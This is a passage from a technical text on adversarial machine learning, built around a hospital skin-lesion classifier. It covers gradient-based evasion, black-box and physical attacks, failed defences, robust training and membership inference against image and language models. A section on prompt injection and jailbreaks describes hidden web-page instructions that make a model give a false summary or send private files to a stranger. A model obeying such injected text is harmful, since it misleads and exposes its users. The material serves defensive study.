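The norm ‖δ‖_p measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any colour value in the picture. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common limit is 8/255 under ℓ∞, which lets the attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The changes within the limit make up the attack's constraint set, Δ.

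### Following the gradient

Within the constraint set, the attacker looks for the change that most increases the loss for the correct label:

max ℓ(f_w(x + δ), y), over all δ in Δ.

In evasion, unlike in poisoning, the parameters w are fixed, so the attacker has only one optimisation to solve. An attacker who knows the model can solve it approximately using the gradient. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

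A linear classifier shows why small changes to an input can be enough to change its label. Suppose the classifier has 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and labels a lesion malignant when the weighted sum is above zero. A malignant lesion scores +1.5, and an attacker can change each feature by 0.02. The attacker lowers the features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change reduces the score by only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, but 1,000 of them reduce it by 2, to −0.5, and the classifier labels the lesion benign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.06.

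An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can shift a linear score by up to ε Σ|w_i|, where w_i are the model's weights. This sum grows with the number of features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 features.

The fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to a neural network. The attacker computes the loss for the correct label, takes its gradient with respect to every number in the picture, keeps only the signs, and moves each number by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

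x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x ℓ(f_w(x), y)).

For the linear classifier, this single step is the best possible attack because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so one long step may be less effective than the attacker expected.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x ℓ(f_w(x_t), y))).

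Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the constraint set back to the nearest allowed value. If a colour value starts at 120, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2, four steps upwards bring it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient changes sign, the value comes down again. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a framework for testing robustness, uses this limit and step size with 100 steps by default.

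An attacker can sometimes use the same change on many images. Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, which cause errors when added to most images and also work on networks with other architectures.

### Attacks without access to the model

The clinic cannot see the hospitals' parameters, but it receives a probability for each photograph. In a score-based attack, it can estimate the gradient by raising one colour value slightly, then lowering it, and comparing the two probabilities. Doing this for all 150,528 values would take about 300,000 queries for one step, so practical methods change many values at once or search at random. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

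The hospitals could hide the probability and return only "benign" or "malignant", but a label-only attack such as the Boundary Attack would still be possible. It starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, moves it towards the original in small random steps, and keeps only the steps that leave the answer wrong. The result is a picture close to the original but just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary.

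A transfer attack uses a substitute model to craft adversarial examples, then uses them against the target. It can work without querying the target, though copying the target's behaviour first may give a better substitute. The examples transfer because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. The attack's success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is.

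*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) shows that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. It examines a 2021 competition in which contestants rewrote the code of ten phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) so that seven detectors would miss them. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winning team of two used only 320 queries but took 42 days, partly because they waited to see how their rivals were doing. A contestant working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The fourth-place team used 9,982 queries, probably in an automated search that took little work.

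### Programs, network traffic and physical objects

The contestants could change as much code as they liked, provided the pages still looked the same in a browser. A limit on pixel changes would not describe this constraint, and it makes even less sense for malware, where what matters is that the program still works. Changing a single byte can stop a program from running, while an attacker may be able to add thousands of unexecuted bytes without affecting what the program does.

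The features of network traffic can depend on one another. A detector might use the number of packets in a connection, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. An attack designed for images would adjust these three numbers separately and might produce 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 700 bytes per packet, which is impossible because the average would have to be 500. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method called FENCE that preserves such dependencies during the gradient search.

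Even with a consistent set of features, the attacker still needs a real program or connection that produces them. Researchers have built such programs for Android malware. With live traffic, the attacker must also alter packets before knowing which ones will follow. A test that ignores these limits can count attacks that nobody could carry out. Testers can also miss attacks by allowing only small changes, because some large changes leave the malware working.

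A patient who sticks a pattern on the skin doesn't control the camera, so the pattern has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. Attackers can account for this by averaging the loss over many simulated views. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

### Defences that failed

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly broken several published defences at a time. That year, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Researchers later found that detecting such inputs is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

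Other defences masked the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose a classifier first rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a change. Somewhat larger changes can still alter the answer. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated several similar defences by replacing the step that masked the gradient with a smooth approximation when they computed it.

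In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. Many of the defences' inventors had tried attacks themselves, but these were too weak. In their 2025 benchmark, Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They also tested whether AI agents could break defences. In March 2025 the best agent succeeded against 21% of real-world defences, but that figure is now out of date.

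This history led to stricter tests. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 checklist that calls for researchers to use adaptive attacks, try several kinds and check that each has converged. AutoAttack, now the usual benchmark, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD, one looks for the nearest boundary between classes, and one relies only on queries, so masking the gradient does not stop it.

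A model's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one model had an accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all models that lack special training to below 10%. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness, because an attack designed for that model might reduce its accuracy further.

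### Adversarial training and its price

Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop:

min over w of (1/n) Σ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_w(x_i + δ), y_i).

For each example, the inner part of adversarial training searches for the most harmful permitted change, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer part then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered example, using the correct label. If the inner search takes three steps, each training step needs about four gradient computations instead of one. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and it may affect the privacy of the training data.

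*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy for 186 models on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for robust image classifiers. The table shows the most robust model in each category as of July 2026. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. The last column gives the best accuracy on unaltered images of any model without adversarial training.

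| Dataset | Limit on the change | Robust model, unaltered images | Robust model, under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. Differences in architecture explain part of the gap between the robust and the ordinary models. Bunzel compared the robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found an average loss of 8.5 percentage points.

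Whether this loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. Even if the best ordinary ImageNet model got every attacked picture wrong, it would still have higher overall accuracy than the robust model unless about one picture in six were adversarial. For the hospitals, however, missing a deliberately disguised malignant lesion may matter far more than an ordinary error, and overall accuracy counts all errors equally.

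Adversarial training also protects only against the kind of change used in training. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust models see categories as people do, using four robust ImageNet classifiers whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. They generated 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked sixty people to choose between the two proposed categories. The models matched an individual's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time.

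The four models' scores are not as bad as they sound, because their average had to be 50%. When two models give opposite answers, exactly one of them can agree with the viewer. Results for 17 other robust models, not used to make the pictures, are more informative. Those models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A model can resist small pixel changes and still place its decision boundaries where people would not.

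### Guarantees from smoothing and verification

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain distance. The owner adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original hardly alters the distribution of the noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the leading answer has a probability of at least p, no change with an ℓ2 size below

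R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. In this formula, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is about 0.64.

A change of size 0.64, the limit of the guarantee, moves each colour value in a photograph by less than half a step out of 255 when spread evenly over all 150,528 values. An attacker who moves every value by 4 steps makes a change of size 6.1, which is far outside the guarantee. Adding more noise extends the radius but makes the picture harder to classify, and inputs without a clear majority get no guarantee.

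Formal verification tries to prove that no permitted change alters the answer. One approach calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. In the linear example, changes of up to 0.02 per feature give a score between −0.5 and 3.5, so verification fails. If the limit is 0.01, the score stays between 0.5 and 2.5, which proves that the answer is safe. In a deep network, the estimated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method can fail to prove that a safe answer is safe. More exact methods avoid some of these failures but take much more computation. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that verification scales poorly and supports only certain mathematical operations.

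Both guarantees apply only to a specified set of changes, so neither helps the hospitals if a clinic crops the telltale edge of a lesion out of a photograph.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Prompt injection adds instructions to the model's input that override those of the developer or the user. Like evasion, both attack a trained model through its input. Some attackers use gradients to search for effective text, and text found using an open model may also work on a closed one.

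Some prompt injections fit the definition of evasion well. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and a model then gives its user a false summary of that page, the attacker has altered an input and the output is wrong. Other injections make an agent send private files to a stranger, which breaks privacy as well as integrity. Jailbreaks fit less well, because there may be no original input to alter and no true label to preserve. The user may write anything, and the output is wrong only by the developer's rules.

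NIST's separate scheme for generative models reflects these differences and adds misuse as an attacker's goal. It also distinguishes attacks by the user from indirect injections, in which the user may be the victim. In some cases, though, evasion and prompt injection differ little. A spammer can get a message past a language model used as a spam filter by rewording it, which is evasion, or by adding an instruction to let it pass, which is prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models remained vulnerable to many prompt-based attacks, and that current tests may underestimate what attackers with more time could do.

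### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector that analyses screenshots. Among pages imitating the 40 most commonly targeted sites, the detector marked 9,174 as uncertain in July 2022. The researchers went through 4,600 of these before finding 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector. Attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Some had removed the name or the logo. The researchers found no sign that attackers had used gradients.

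The researchers could not rule out that attackers had used gradients, because a finished picture does not show how somebody made it. Their sample would also be missing the most successful attacks of any kind, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked uncertain.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They tested seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages and analysed 6,000 failures by hand. Attackers had removed or recoloured logos, written "FACEBOOK" in capitals, or taken out the login form that a detector checked for. The researchers also fooled detectors by applying calculated perturbations to logos, and these perturbations transferred between detectors. Attackers could therefore use such methods, but simpler ones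 are often enough.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave an economic explanation in 2022. He argued that the main expense of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks without recognisable traces, not the optimisation. The model may also be only one of several obstacles. On Facebook, for example, a spammer must get past checks for automation, fake accounts and unusual activity before a content classifier matters, and usually cannot tell which check blocked the attempt.

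Face verification has attracted similarly simple attacks. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, which several US states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of other people. The figure excludes any attempts that went undetected. In a later case, federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used wigs and fake driving licences to get through ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

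Most of these tricks fall outside the constraint sets that researchers usually study. Cropping a logo by a few pixels can change almost every pixel value by a large amount, although a person sees the same logo. A detector with a high score under AutoAttack could still fail on the cropped logo.

### When evasion exposes private data

Evasion breaks integrity, but it can also expose private data when the model is meant to protect that data. Suppose the hospitals use a detector to find and blur name tags before a photograph enters an archive that researchers can read. If somebody alters a photograph so that the detector misses the tag, the patient's name goes into the archive. A text filter that removes names and addresses from medical notes could fail in the same way when someone disguises the spelling. An impostor who passes the face verification on another person's account may gain access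 to that person's records.

In other cases, evasion protects privacy. A person who wears patterned glasses frames to avoid recognition by a surveillance camera is an attacker in the operator's threat model, but the evasion protects the wearer's own identity.

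## Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, such as a labeled photograph of a lesion, tries to determine whether it was in the training data. A clinic that queries the hospitals' classifier could be such an attacker. The attack reveals only whether the record was included, and how sensitive that is depends on what the people in the training set have in common.

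### When membership is a secret

Suppose the three hospitals train a second model to predict how well a patient will respond to a melanoma drug from blood values and genetic variants. Every patient in its training set has melanoma. An insurer that has a customer's test results but not the diagnosis could learn the diagnosis by finding out that the results were in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) give much the same example in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Membership in the lesion classifier's training set shows only that somebody had a lesion photographed at one of the three hospitals, because that set also contains harmless moles.

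Shokri and colleagues distinguish membership inference from what a model reveals about people in general. If a model shows that a visible trait often goes with a genetic disease, anyone can draw conclusions about a person with the trait, even if that person's record was not in the training data. No useful model can avoid this. Membership inference concerns the additional risk to a person from having their record used for training.

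Membership inference can also help people whose data is used in training. Rigaki and Garcia (2020), in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*, note that it could expose a company that trained on data without permission. They also report an argument by Veale and colleagues that a model is more likely to count as personal data under EU data protection law if an attack can link it to identifiable people.

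### The game

Researchers define the attack as a game between a challenger and an attacker. In the version of Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, it runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws a training set D from a population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from D, and on tails, a fresh record from the same population that is not in D.
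3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label. He or she may query the model and draw other records from the population, and then guesses how the coin fell.

In the membership inference game, blind guessing wins half the time. The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The game assumes that members and non-members are equally common and that they come from the same population. These assumptions rarely hold outside the laboratory.

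### Why a model's answers differ on records it was trained on

Training lowers the loss on the records in D, and on other records only to the extent that they resemble those in D. The classifier might give a photograph of a malignant lesion a 0.95 probability of malignancy if the photograph was in D, and 0.80 if it was not. The difference is usually larger when a model overfits, meaning it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Overfitting is more likely with small datasets, so *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes models trained on small groups of hospital patients as more vulnerable than those trained on millions of records.

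Overfitting is measured as an average over all records, and some records leak far more than the average. Leaving out one photograph of an ordinary mole hardly changes the classifier, because hundreds of similar photographs remain. A photograph of a rare lesion next to a tattoo may resemble nothing else in the training data, so the classifier labels it correctly only if it has memorised it. Feldman and Zhang demonstrated this effect, and Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment by training 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For some pictures, the loss was nearly the same whether or not the picture was in the training set, while for others, the losses of models trained with the picture hardly overlapped with those of models trained without it.

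Good average performance therefore does not protect an unusual patient. In the same paper, attacks at very low false-positive rates identified more training-set members from CIFAR-10 models with 90% test accuracy than from ImageNet models with 65%, although the CIFAR-10 models overfitted less. Feldman's work also suggests that a model may have to memorise some rare records to reach the best possible accuracy, in which case the hospitals could not remove the leak without making the classifier less accurate.

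### The loss threshold and shadow models

The simplest attack, proposed by Yeom and colleagues, computes the loss on the record and answers "member" if

ℓ(f_w(x), y) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with another 25,000 as non-members. It was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack most confidently calls members, only 48% were members. Many pictures are simply easy, and the model has a low loss on them whether or not it was trained on them. The attack did identify non-members well: all of the 1% with the highest loss had been left out of training.

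In a shadow-model attack, the attacker collects data resembling the target model's training data, splits it, and trains several "shadow" models of the same kind as the target. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can label its outputs "in" or "out" and train another classifier, the attack model, to tell the two apart. They then apply the attack model to the target's output. Shokri and colleagues, who invented the method, trained a separate attack model for each class because outputs differ between classes.

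They tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 retail records. The median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, where guessing would score 50%. It exceeded 70% on hospital discharge data from Texas. The attacker does not need real data. One variant starts from a random record and changes it step by step, keeping the changes that make the target model more confident, until the record is realistic enough to train a shadow model on. With these artificial records, accuracy against Google's models was still 90%. *ML-Leaks* (2018) later reduced the work the attack requires by using a single shadow model.

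### The likelihood-ratio attack

Neither method allows for how easy a particular record is. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, does so by asking what the model's output on this one record would look like in each of the two cases. Carlini and colleagues carry it out in five steps:

1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the record in the training set and half without it.
2. Query each one for p, the probability it gives to the record's correct label.
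3. Convert p into a score, φ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The probabilities bunch up near 0 or 1, but the scores roughly follow a normal curve.
4. Fit one normal curve to the scores of the models trained with the record and another to the scores of those trained without it.
5. Query the target model, compute its score s, and divide the height of the first curve at s by the height of the second. The record counts as a member if this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

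The last step follows the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, which implies that, for a given false-positive rate, no test finds more members than one that thresholds the likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates the true ratio because it uses one number instead of the whole model.

Suppose that for one photograph the scores have mean 3 when it was in the training set and mean 0 when it was not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. These means correspond to probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.50 for the correct label. The hospitals' classifier gives the photograph a probability of 0.924, which is a score of 2.5. The likelihood ratio is

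exp(−(2.5 − 3)²/2) / exp(−(2.5 − 0)²/2) = exp(3) ≈ 20.

The observed score is 20 times as likely if the photograph was in the training set as if it was not. Differential privacy caps this ratio, but nothing caps it here. A ratio of 20 seems like strong evidence of membership.

The probability that a patient was a member depends on how likely membership was beforehand. If a coin flip decided membership, as in the game, the probability is now 20/21, or about 95%. But if the hospitals trained on 1% of the patients who might have been included, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of about 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%, so about five out of six such accusations would be wrong.

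### Why researchers report very low false-positive rates

The same two curves show how the choice of threshold affects an attack. The figures in the last column of the table apply when 1% of the candidates are members.

| Score needed to flag a record | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Accuracy with equal numbers of members and non-members | Share of flagged records that are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
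| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 69.1% | 84.3% | 53% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46.4% | 73.2% | 82% |

The first threshold has the best accuracy and the least believable accusations, because 6.7% of a large crowd of non-members far outnumbers nearly all of a few members. As the threshold rises, accuracy falls and the accusations become more reliable. (A score of exactly 2.5 means a 17% chance of membership, but the second row also includes records with higher scores.)

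Average accuracy also does not show how an attack's successes are distributed. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks that are both 50.05% accurate. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Only the first is useful to an attacker, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower.

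Older attacks look much weaker when judged by the share of members they find at a low false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss threshold found 0.0% of members, the attack of Shokri and colleagues found 0.3%, and LiRA found 8.4%. Their accuracies were much closer, at 59.4%, 59.6% and 63.8%. An attack by Long and colleagues that concentrates on outliers had an accuracy of only 53.5% but found 2.2% of members, more than the first two.

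Most of LiRA's computation goes into training shadow models. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 256, at about six minutes each, or roughly 26 hours of computing. A less demanding version trains only models without the target record, so the attacker can prepare them before choosing a target. It found at most a fifth fewer members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* describes RMIA, which can work with a single reference model (another name for a shadow model). Attackers who can also poison the training data may do better still.

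### Attacks on carefully trained models

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that such results exaggerate the danger. In their baseline, which copied the original LiRA set-up, a CIFAR-10 model's loss on new images was 71 times its loss on training images. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as more varied image alterations during training, reduced that ratio to 1.9 and lowered LiRA's true-positive rate from 10.3% to 2.7%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When they started from a model already trained on ImageNet, the true-positive rate fell to 0.5%. With these changes, the classifier's accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then to 97.0%.

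Their second objection is that researchers usually set the threshold using the target's own scores on known members and non-members, which a real attacker does not have. Jebreel and Sánchez set it from shadow models instead, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Against the CIFAR-10 model with the remedies, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between targets. About 91% of the flagged records were members when 10% of candidates were members, and about 67% when 1% were. The set of flagged records also changed considerably when they repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds.

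An attacker of this kind could seldom be sure about one person. But 0.5% is also an average, and among 30,000 training records it would still be about 150 people. The 67% is also much higher than the 1% the attacker started with. The hospitals should use the remedies, but they should not treat them as a guarantee.

They could also undo some of the benefit by training several models on the same photographs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, attacked several models trained for different tasks on the same data and combined the outputs. This beat the best attack on any single model by 7.8% in accuracy on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, and by 18.4% on the face dataset UTKFace. These are average accuracies, with the faults described above, but the direction of the result is not in doubt because an attacker can always ignore an extra model.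 Huang and colleagues also found that models for dissimilar tasks leaked more in combination than models for similar ones, and auditing each model separately would miss this combined leakage.

### Language models: the dispute over pretraining

Membership in pretraining data is hard to infer because the dataset is huge and the model typically trains on each text only once. Several papers nevertheless reported success, with an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance. It averages performance over all thresholds.

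Many of these results came from flawed tests. Outsiders do not know what a commercial model was trained on, so researchers treated texts from before the model's cut-off date as members and later texts as non-members. Members and non-members should come from the same population, but these groups differed by date. A text that mentions an event of 2023 cannot be in a dataset collected in 2022, so it can be identified as a non-member without querying the model. Das and colleagues built classifiers with no access to the model, called "blind baselines", which outperformed the best reported attacks on several published benchmarks. When Duan and colleagues drew members and non-members from the same population, most attacks did little better than guessing.

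That left open whether the attacks were weak or there was no membership signal to find. Most of the attacks had avoided reference models, since pretraining even one large model is expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, pretrained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of a pool of web text, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each attack.

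The attack worked, though not well, with an AUC between 0.547 and 0.699 after one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter. The AUC did not rise or fall steadily with model size. It was 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 at 1 billion. Repeating the data made more difference. A model with 44 million parameters reached 0.620 after one pass over its data, and 0.744 after two passes over half as much. In a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

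Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to emit any of those 713 with meaningful probability, so an attacker can sometimes detect a training text without being able to recover it. Many individual membership predictions also changed when the researchers retrained the model with a different random seed.

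OLMo 2, a language model whose training data and procedure are public, allowed a cleaner test on real documents. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the 1-billion-parameter version's original training, but added one document from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document of each pair to add. The Allen Institute for AI had published a model trained on the same data in the same order without the added documents, which served as a nearly ideal reference.

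The main analysis covers 4,832 document pairs in which the model was trained on the inserted document exactly once. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more in likelihood than its partner, so training on a document once has a detectable effect. However, the AUC was 0.767, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the attack found only 3.8% of the inserted documents. At that rate, if 0.2% of candidates were members, more than 99% of flagged documents would be non-members.

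No outsider has the ideal reference model. A model trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.745. An older public checkpoint of OLMo 2 gave 0.603, and the best attack without a reference model gave 0.566. Earlier attacks thus failed partly because low-compute attacks are weak, but even the best reference model did not make single documents easy to identify.

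Three things did make detection easier:

- *Repetition.* For scientific papers, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% rose from 6% after one reading to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. With only about 100 pairs at each higher level, the exact figures are uncertain.
- *The type of text.* With a separate threshold for each source, the attack found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which are short and formulaic, but only 5.5% of scientific papers.
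- *Numbers.* To show that somebody had trained on a whole collection, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. With the older checkpoint as the reference, it took 87.

On average, 89% of the difference in likelihood remained after the later training that turns OLMo 2 into an assistant. Hayes et al. and Banaei et al. agree on the main point, that one pass leaves a real but faint trace of most texts. Neither group studied models larger than about 1 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's largest models is unknown.

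### Language models: fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models are easier to attack because the dataset is smaller, training often passes over it several times, and the attacker can often download the original model to use as a reference. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its medical notes faces this risk.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, studied why comparing average losses still misses many members. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 10,000 texts, three times over. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members. It fell for non-members too because fine-tuning also teaches the model the subject's vocabulary, which both groups share. A few technical terms with very large drops dominate the average but don't indicate membership.

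The attack slides a short window along the text and records, at each position, only whether the fine-tuned model has a lower loss than the original. Its score is the share of windows where the loss is lower, which limits the influence of any single term. Across eleven datasets, the average AUC was 0.839, against 0.754 for the best earlier attack. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of members instead of 5.2%. The attack still missed most members at that rate, even in fine-tuning, but a leak of one note in seven would hardly be acceptable to a hospital.

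Flawed comparisons still appear. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) attack fine-tuned models whose weights they can access. They change the weights slightly to raise the loss on a question and its answer, then measure how far the model's internal state moves. They report much better results than earlier attacks. But their non-members are questions about events after pretraining, or questions paired with a false answer. A model without fine-tuning would probably also respond differently to "The capital of France is Lyon". The attack may therefore partly detect novelty or falsehood, just as the blind baselines detected dates.

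### Can a membership score prove that a text was used?

Authors and publishers who sue AI companies want to use membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that it cannot serve this purpose. The evidence is convincing only if the test's false-positive rate, the chance that it flags a text the model was not trained on, is known to be low. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model without the text, perhaps many times, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do this.

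The obvious substitutes fail. Texts published after the cut-off date differ from the disputed text in more than membership. Texts from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but they can't be used to test older works, and the developer may have copied the website a year before the cut-off. A third proposal is to compare a published text with drafts that its author kept private. Zhang and colleagues argue against this with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web without any of her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because the name appears in reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages.

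Banaei and colleagues measured an error of this kind. Training a model on scientific papers also raised the likelihood it assigned to scientific papers outside the training data. When they compared 13 such papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding papers would not have corrected this, because the bias affects all of them. Their own result with 13 pairs depends on partners from the same source, a close reference model, and a random choice within each pair. A publisher in court usually has none of these.

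Attacks also often flag non-members that resemble a member, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. An accused company could use this to discredit an auditor's evidence. The error may matter little to a patient. If the classifier was trained on one photograph of a lesion and the attack flags another taken a minute later, it still reveals that the patient's data was used. The error matters more when the claim is that one particular text was in the training data.

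The objection does not apply to a developer who tests a model before release. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) points out that such a developer is both challenger and attacker, and so knows which records were in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues also propose three kinds of evidence that would hold up. One is to make the model emit a long passage of the text, which it would hardly do by chance. Another is the canary, a random string that the owner hides in a web page before anyone collects it. Suppose the owner draws the string at random from 1,000 candidates and later ranks all of them by the model's loss. If the model was not trained on the canary, every rank is equally likely, and the chance that it comes among the top k is at most

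k / 1,000.

A canary that ranks in the top 10 is therefore evidence of membership with a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and the test requires no retraining. The canary must be meaningless so that no one quotes it elsewhere. Detection in OLMo 2 rose steeply with repetition, so an owner would benefit from planting the same canary on many pages. A developer who strips hidden text from web pages would still remove it.

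The third option is a watermark. The owner writes with a slight preference for words from a secret random list, and a model trained on the text picks up some of that preference. Tests have detected the preference when as little as 5% of the training text carried the watermark. That share is plausible in fine-tuning, but it is far more than one publisher contributes to a web-scale dataset.

None of this helps a patient who suspects that the hospitals used an old photograph without permission, because the photograph contains no canary or watermark and the classifier returns only a probability. An insurer who wants to raise that patient's premium may accept a score that makes membership likely, since the insurer does not have to convince a judge.

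## Recovering training records, facts about the dataset and the model itself

A membership attack starts from a record that the attacker already has. Other attackers start with less information and try to recover things such as a missing entry in someone's record, the full text of a document, a fact about the whole dataset, or the model's parameters. Researchers distinguish five such attacks on a trained model.

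| Attack | What the attacker obtains | Victim | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | A typical input for one class | A person, if the class is one person | The parameters, or many queries that return scores |
| Attribute inference | A missing value in a person's record | That person | The rest of the record, with queries or the parameters |
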